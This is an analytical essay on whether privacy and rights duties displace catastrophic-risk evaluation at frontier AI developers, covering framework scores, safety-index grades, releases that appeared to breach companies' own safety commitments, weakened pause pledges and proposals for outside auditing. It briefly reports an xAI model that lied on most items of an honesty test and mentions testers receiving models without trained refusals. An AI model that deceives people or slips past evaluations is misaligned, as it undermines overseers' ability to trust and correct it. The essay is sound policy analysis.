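Annual reports are written for investors, and system cards for customers, researchers and regulators. Listed companies in the United States must tell investors about risks to the business, such as discrimination lawsuits. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but not of their bias tests. Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) can stay private.

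Alphabet could therefore discuss discrimination in its annual report and loss of control in a model card without treating either as more important. Saeri and colleagues would have recorded only the discussion of discrimination. Customers are another audience, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the web page that launched those models, has a heading on data privacy alongside those on coding and cybersecurity.

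Disclosure is a poor measure of effort, even within one kind of document. A developer that spends a month auditing a model for bias but publishes only a sentence saying so would score 1 on Reuel and colleagues' scale, while one that runs a public benchmark overnight and describes the method in full could score 3. A developer that spends 120 hours on a DPIA and keeps it confidential scores nothing. Catastrophic-risk work can also be hard to see, because developers have good reason to withhold details of biology tests that might help an attacker.

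This record doesn't fit a simple crowding-out explanation well. In developers' release documents, privacy scored lower than bias and sensitive content, and OpenAI and Anthropic give catastrophic risk the most prominent place in their cards. If privacy and rights duties were absorbing most of the effort developers put into risk, these documents should be strong on privacy and weak on weapons and cyberattacks. The privacy work may well be in unpublished DPIAs, but then published documents can't support the crowding-out claim either. The contrast between 85% and 15% mainly reflects what a mixed group of listed companies chooses to tell investors.

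The published documents are somewhat more consistent with catastrophic-risk work displacing rights work than with the reverse. Bias reporting fell sharply after the middle of 2024, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found that company documents increasingly covered weapons and cyberattacks over roughly the same period. But environmental reporting fell even further, and catastrophic-risk work is unlikely to have displaced it, because publishing a model's energy use takes almost none of a biologist's or penetration tester's time. Politics and reputation, the explanations interviewees gave, could account for both declines.

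The rebound in bias scores also gives some reason to doubt that bias reporting and catastrophic-risk work compete directly. It came in the quarter when Article 55 of the AI Act began to apply and gave the largest developers more catastrophic-risk work. If the two competed directly, bias reporting should have fallen further. This is weak evidence because it rests on only 11 models, and most of them may have come from developers that Article 55 does not cover.

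Having to publish documents can also change how much work a company does. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their carbon emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after a law required them to report emissions every year. SB 53 could have a similar effect on catastrophic-risk evaluation, because a developer that must describe its tests in public will not want them to look weak. No comparable rule makes developers publish their bias or privacy tests, so a developer with too few staff for both has a reason to put catastrophic-risk work first and do less bias and privacy testing. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, after Reuel and colleagues had finished collecting their reports.

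## Other explanations for weak catastrophic-risk evaluation

If a developer no longer had to carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), its lawyers, engineers and executives would have some extra time. Premise 4 of the crowding-out argument is that the developer would spend that time on catastrophic-risk evaluation, but that depends on what limits evaluation now. If developers test too little because they are racing one another, or because nobody yet knows how to test for some dangers, the extra time would probably go to other work or achieve little.

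### How far evaluation falls short

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have received only 54%.

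The scores are low partly because AI developers have had a few years to develop their practices, while aviation has had decades. The scores also measure what companies promise rather than how they test, so a company that tests carefully but describes its commitments vaguely scores badly.

Grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) come closer to measuring evaluation itself. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade AI companies from A to F. The risk assessment grade covers the tests that companies have run on their current models. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a B and Google DeepMind got a C+. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, all three got a C+ and no other company got above a D+.

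The drop in two of the grades is hard to interpret because reviewers decide how much each piece of evidence counts, and they may expect more as models become more dangerous. Their specific complaints are more informative. No company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which compares what people can do with and without the model's help. Almost no company had let independent experts check its evaluations. One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test.

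Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation for the December grades, according to Fortune (2025). His explanation and the crowding-out argument could both be partly right, because they concern different kinds of regulation.

### Release dates and competition

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, while earlier testers had been given months. The newspaper attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

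Companies' survey answers suggest that outside testing is still short. The Future of Life Institute sent developers a survey in April 2026, and five replied. Two said the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before a release was two to three weeks, or 10 to 15 business days. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The comparison is slightly unfair to the companies, because outsiders can design part of a test before they see the model.

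OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished only after its own staff had begun using the model widely. A model can do damage during that time too. The July attack on Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three releases that appeared to break developers' own rules. The first was GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model with "High" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's catastrophic-risk policy, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the policy's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, but it had no robust way to test for that ability.

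xAI, the developer of the Grok models, promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code.

Google upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model on 12 February 2026. The upgrade scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had carried out additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the upgrade had been running on this new model from the start.

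OpenAI and xAI already had worrying test results when they released their models. More testers or more testing time would not have changed what the companies did with those results. Lack of time could explain Google's late model card, but Google could also have delayed the release by a week.

Developers sometimes delay a model's public launch when a government asks them to. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 a limited release, which allowed time to assess the model's capabilities before its public launch on 9 July. A developer that can hold back a model for officials can presumably also do so for its own evaluators.

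### Weaker promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 removed that promise. Williams and Freund explain that one of the two main reasons Anthropic gave was that catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers, so if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

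Anthropic's second reason is more directly related to evaluation. Under the old framework, discovering a dangerous capability could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. Holden Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements because of it. Neither hiring more testers nor abolishing DPIAs would relieve this pressure. Dropping the promise might, because a bad result now commits the company to less. Anthropic could therefore evaluate its models more honestly, while the results have less effect on what it releases.

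Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to think that honesty was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Anthropic now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals instead. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed a minimum number of staff or amount of money to those goals. Such a commitment would protect catastrophic-risk work from every competing demand, including product launches.

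OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a comment published with the Future of Life Institute's July grades that the race for capabilities had become "more extreme".

Companies did not mention privacy or human rights duties in any of their explanations for these releases and changed promises, although those that want lighter regulation had a good reason to. Their silence suggests that competition worried them more than these duties did, though the duties may still take time.

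### Immature tests and limited access

Developers also lack good methods for some tests. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that there was no rigorous science of AI evaluation. A developer that freed 1,000 hours from privacy and human rights assessments could run its existing tests more often, but that would help little if the tests measured the wrong thing.

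The framework scores help distinguish a lack of methods from a lack of effort. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, a company that adopted all the best practices Stelling and colleagues found would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Companies therefore know how to do much better than most of them do. On risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk to accept and which test results would indicate too much risk, adopting all the best practices would earn a score of only 39%, compared with a median of 17%.

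Crowding out could explain part of the gap on governance, since an independent risk officer or an internal audit takes money and senior managers' attention. It does not easily explain why even the leading companies do badly at risk analysis. It might help explain why no company had committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. A busy team could easily put off such open-ended work, but the next release could keep it busy just as easily as privacy or human rights assessments could.

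Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps, but only if companies let them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it had given some outsiders a version of its model without trained refusals. Google DeepMind had switched off the relevant safety filters but left the model itself unchanged. Both companies ultimately decide what to include about the results in their model documents. OpenAI's testers also need its approval to publish what they learn before a release, although METR, one of the testers, said it had not changed its conclusions after OpenAI's review. These restrictions mostly protect confidential information, and would remain even if there were no privacy regulators.

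### Do developers with heavier privacy duties test less?

If privacy and platform duties strongly crowded out catastrophic-risk evaluation, developers with many such duties should do worse at it than those with few. In the table, the descriptions of duties are rough judgements, the percentages are Stelling and colleagues' framework scores, and the letters are the Future of Life Institute's grades.

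| Developer | Privacy and platform duties | Framework score, 2025 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Very heavy: social networks, US privacy settlement | 21% | D | D+ | D+ |
| Google | Very heavy: search, video, advertising | 20% | C+ | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Growing: ChatGPT now under the Digital Services Act | 33% | B | C+ | C |
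| Anthropic | Lighter: no social network or search engine | 34% | B | C+ | C+ |
| xAI | Light for the developer itself, but it shares an owner with X | 16% | D | D- | F |

Anthropic and Meta fit the prediction, but xAI clearly does not. Google's framework score is low, yet its latest grade for risk assessment equals Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues marked Google's framework down because it often says what the company may do rather than what it will do. The risk assessment grade is the better measure here because it covers tests that companies have run.

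Averages are no more reliable, because they depend on which companies one includes. Meta and Google average 20.5% on framework scores, while Anthropic and xAI average 25%, which looks like modest support for crowding out. Stelling and colleagues also scored Microsoft and Amazon, which have heavy duties, at 18% each, and two smaller developers with light duties, Magic and Cohere, at 11% and 8%. With these four included, companies with heavy duties average about 19% and those with light duties about 17%.

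METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contains a possible small example of displaced attention. Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields in their frameworks, rather than catastrophic risks, and both companies scored below the median. However, Cohere gave a different reason for leaving out some catastrophic risks, saying that research on how likely they are was still methodologically immature.

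Even a clear pattern among five companies would not show what caused it. Google can afford both a large privacy department and a large evaluation team. Anthropic describes itself as having started as a safety research lab, so it would probably test for catastrophic risks however much privacy work it had. Reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and its privacy duties are unlikely to be the reason. Business models matter too. A company that sells advertising handles more personal data than one that mainly sells access to a model, and its customers may ask different questions about safety.

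Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. Meta's privacy reviews have needed fewer people since 2025. By July 2026 its risk assessment grade had risen from D to D+, and reviewers noted that it had done more internal and external evaluations. Premise 4 predicts an improvement like this. But such a small rise could also be due to Meta's launch of a new model, Muse Spark, or to the new catastrophic-risk laws it was facing in the EU and California.

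### Does catastrophic-risk work displace work on everyday harms?

The index grades companies separately on risk assessment and current harms. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest grades for risk assessment and also the three highest for current harms (B-, C and C). xAI did badly on both. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are exceptions, with an F for risk assessment but a C- for current harms. If catastrophic-risk work took resources from everyday safety, the three leading companies should have done badly on current harms.

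These grades suggest that a company's general care and resources matter more than any trade-off between the two kinds of work. But they are weak evidence on privacy and fairness, because user privacy is only one of the nine indicators behind the current harms grade, which also covers topics such as watermarks and military use. Reviewers who think well of a company may also grade it generously on everything.

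Staff numbers would be much better evidence. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on AI safety research. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", and that team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only named teams. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer has hired biologists instead of fairness researchers or has hired both.

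It is still plausible that catastrophic-risk work is displacing privacy and fairness work. Developers reported less on bias after mid-2024, and the Code of Practice prioritizes weapons risks over discrimination. Without headcounts or budgets, nobody can distinguish displacement from the effects of changes in politics or fashion.

### Children and mental health

Duties to protect children and distressed users are more likely than DPIAs to compete for safety teams' time. Families have filed a growing number of lawsuits blaming chatbots for suicides. The potential costs are large. The Future of Life Institute mentions a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over children's safety, which is 375 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

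OpenAI has responded with new tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. In these tests, a simulated user adapts to the model's replies, so testers can find problems that emerge only in long conversations. OpenAI introduced the tests with GPT-5.3 Instant and now includes them in its standard pre-launch evaluations. They therefore compete with catastrophic-risk tests for time before a release and for the attention of whoever approves it. They may also need some of the same engineers, though OpenAI has not said which staff run them.

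Some of this work also helps with catastrophic risk. A simulated user that can detect unhealthy reliance could probably be adapted to test for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four main risks. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. It could use the same ability to quickly withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

The two kinds of testing also need different experts. Psychologists and doctors can judge a conversation about self-harm, but few of them would otherwise test whether a model can help with biological weapons. OpenAI offered $2 million for independent research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications, which suggests that many outsiders want to do this work.

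One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought developers focused too much on a few dangerous capabilities, and called companies that do so "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Whether or not the reviewer is right, repealing privacy law would not free these staff, because the lawsuits concern injuries to users.

### Can outside auditors add capacity?

Independent auditors could let a developer examine catastrophic risks more thoroughly without taking its own staff off other work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's books. An auditor might interview staff, examine how a model was trained and find out who decided to release it.

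Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine individual systems. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

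In September 2026, the American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for the pledge, though the agreement remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and set standards for their internal controls in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

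The companies will therefore hire auditors before writing the standards the auditors are supposed to check. They have also not fully defined which "key areas" the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Auditors who start this early could help improve the standards or spend their first months approving documents.

Audits also add less capacity than the number of hours auditors work. Suppose an audit takes 2,000 hours of the auditors' time and 300 hours of the developer's, for interviews and finding records. If the auditors are new to the field, the net gain is 1,700 hours. If the auditing firm hired half its team from developers' own evaluation teams, 1,000 of the auditors' hours were simply moved from those teams, and the gain falls to 700. Such poaching is more likely when six companies are looking for auditors in the same month.

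Auditors also have a reason to avoid upsetting a developer that chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend developing other ways to pay auditors and having a separate body supervise them.

Audits could become as routine as the privacy checklists described earlier, and Brundage and colleagues list this risk among the most urgent challenges. They suggest that auditors should choose their own tests instead of just confirming the company's results, and that findings should expire when a model changes too much for them to remain valid.

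Gallagher doubts that good auditors are enough if the standards are weak. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law, separate from its voluntary one. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels, and thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as in American accounting, where a non-profit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

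Crowding out can also happen within an audit. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover cyberattacks and stolen models, but also stolen user data, faulty medical information, addiction and self-harm. An auditor with a fixed budget would have to divide its time among these, and could spend most of it on whatever is easiest to verify. Companies could prevent this by commissioning a separate audit of catastrophic risk.

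Congress is considering stronger versions of outside review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the US government block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would rely on independent organisations to check developers. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies' own staff could use them widely. Most of that Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for fees, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts.
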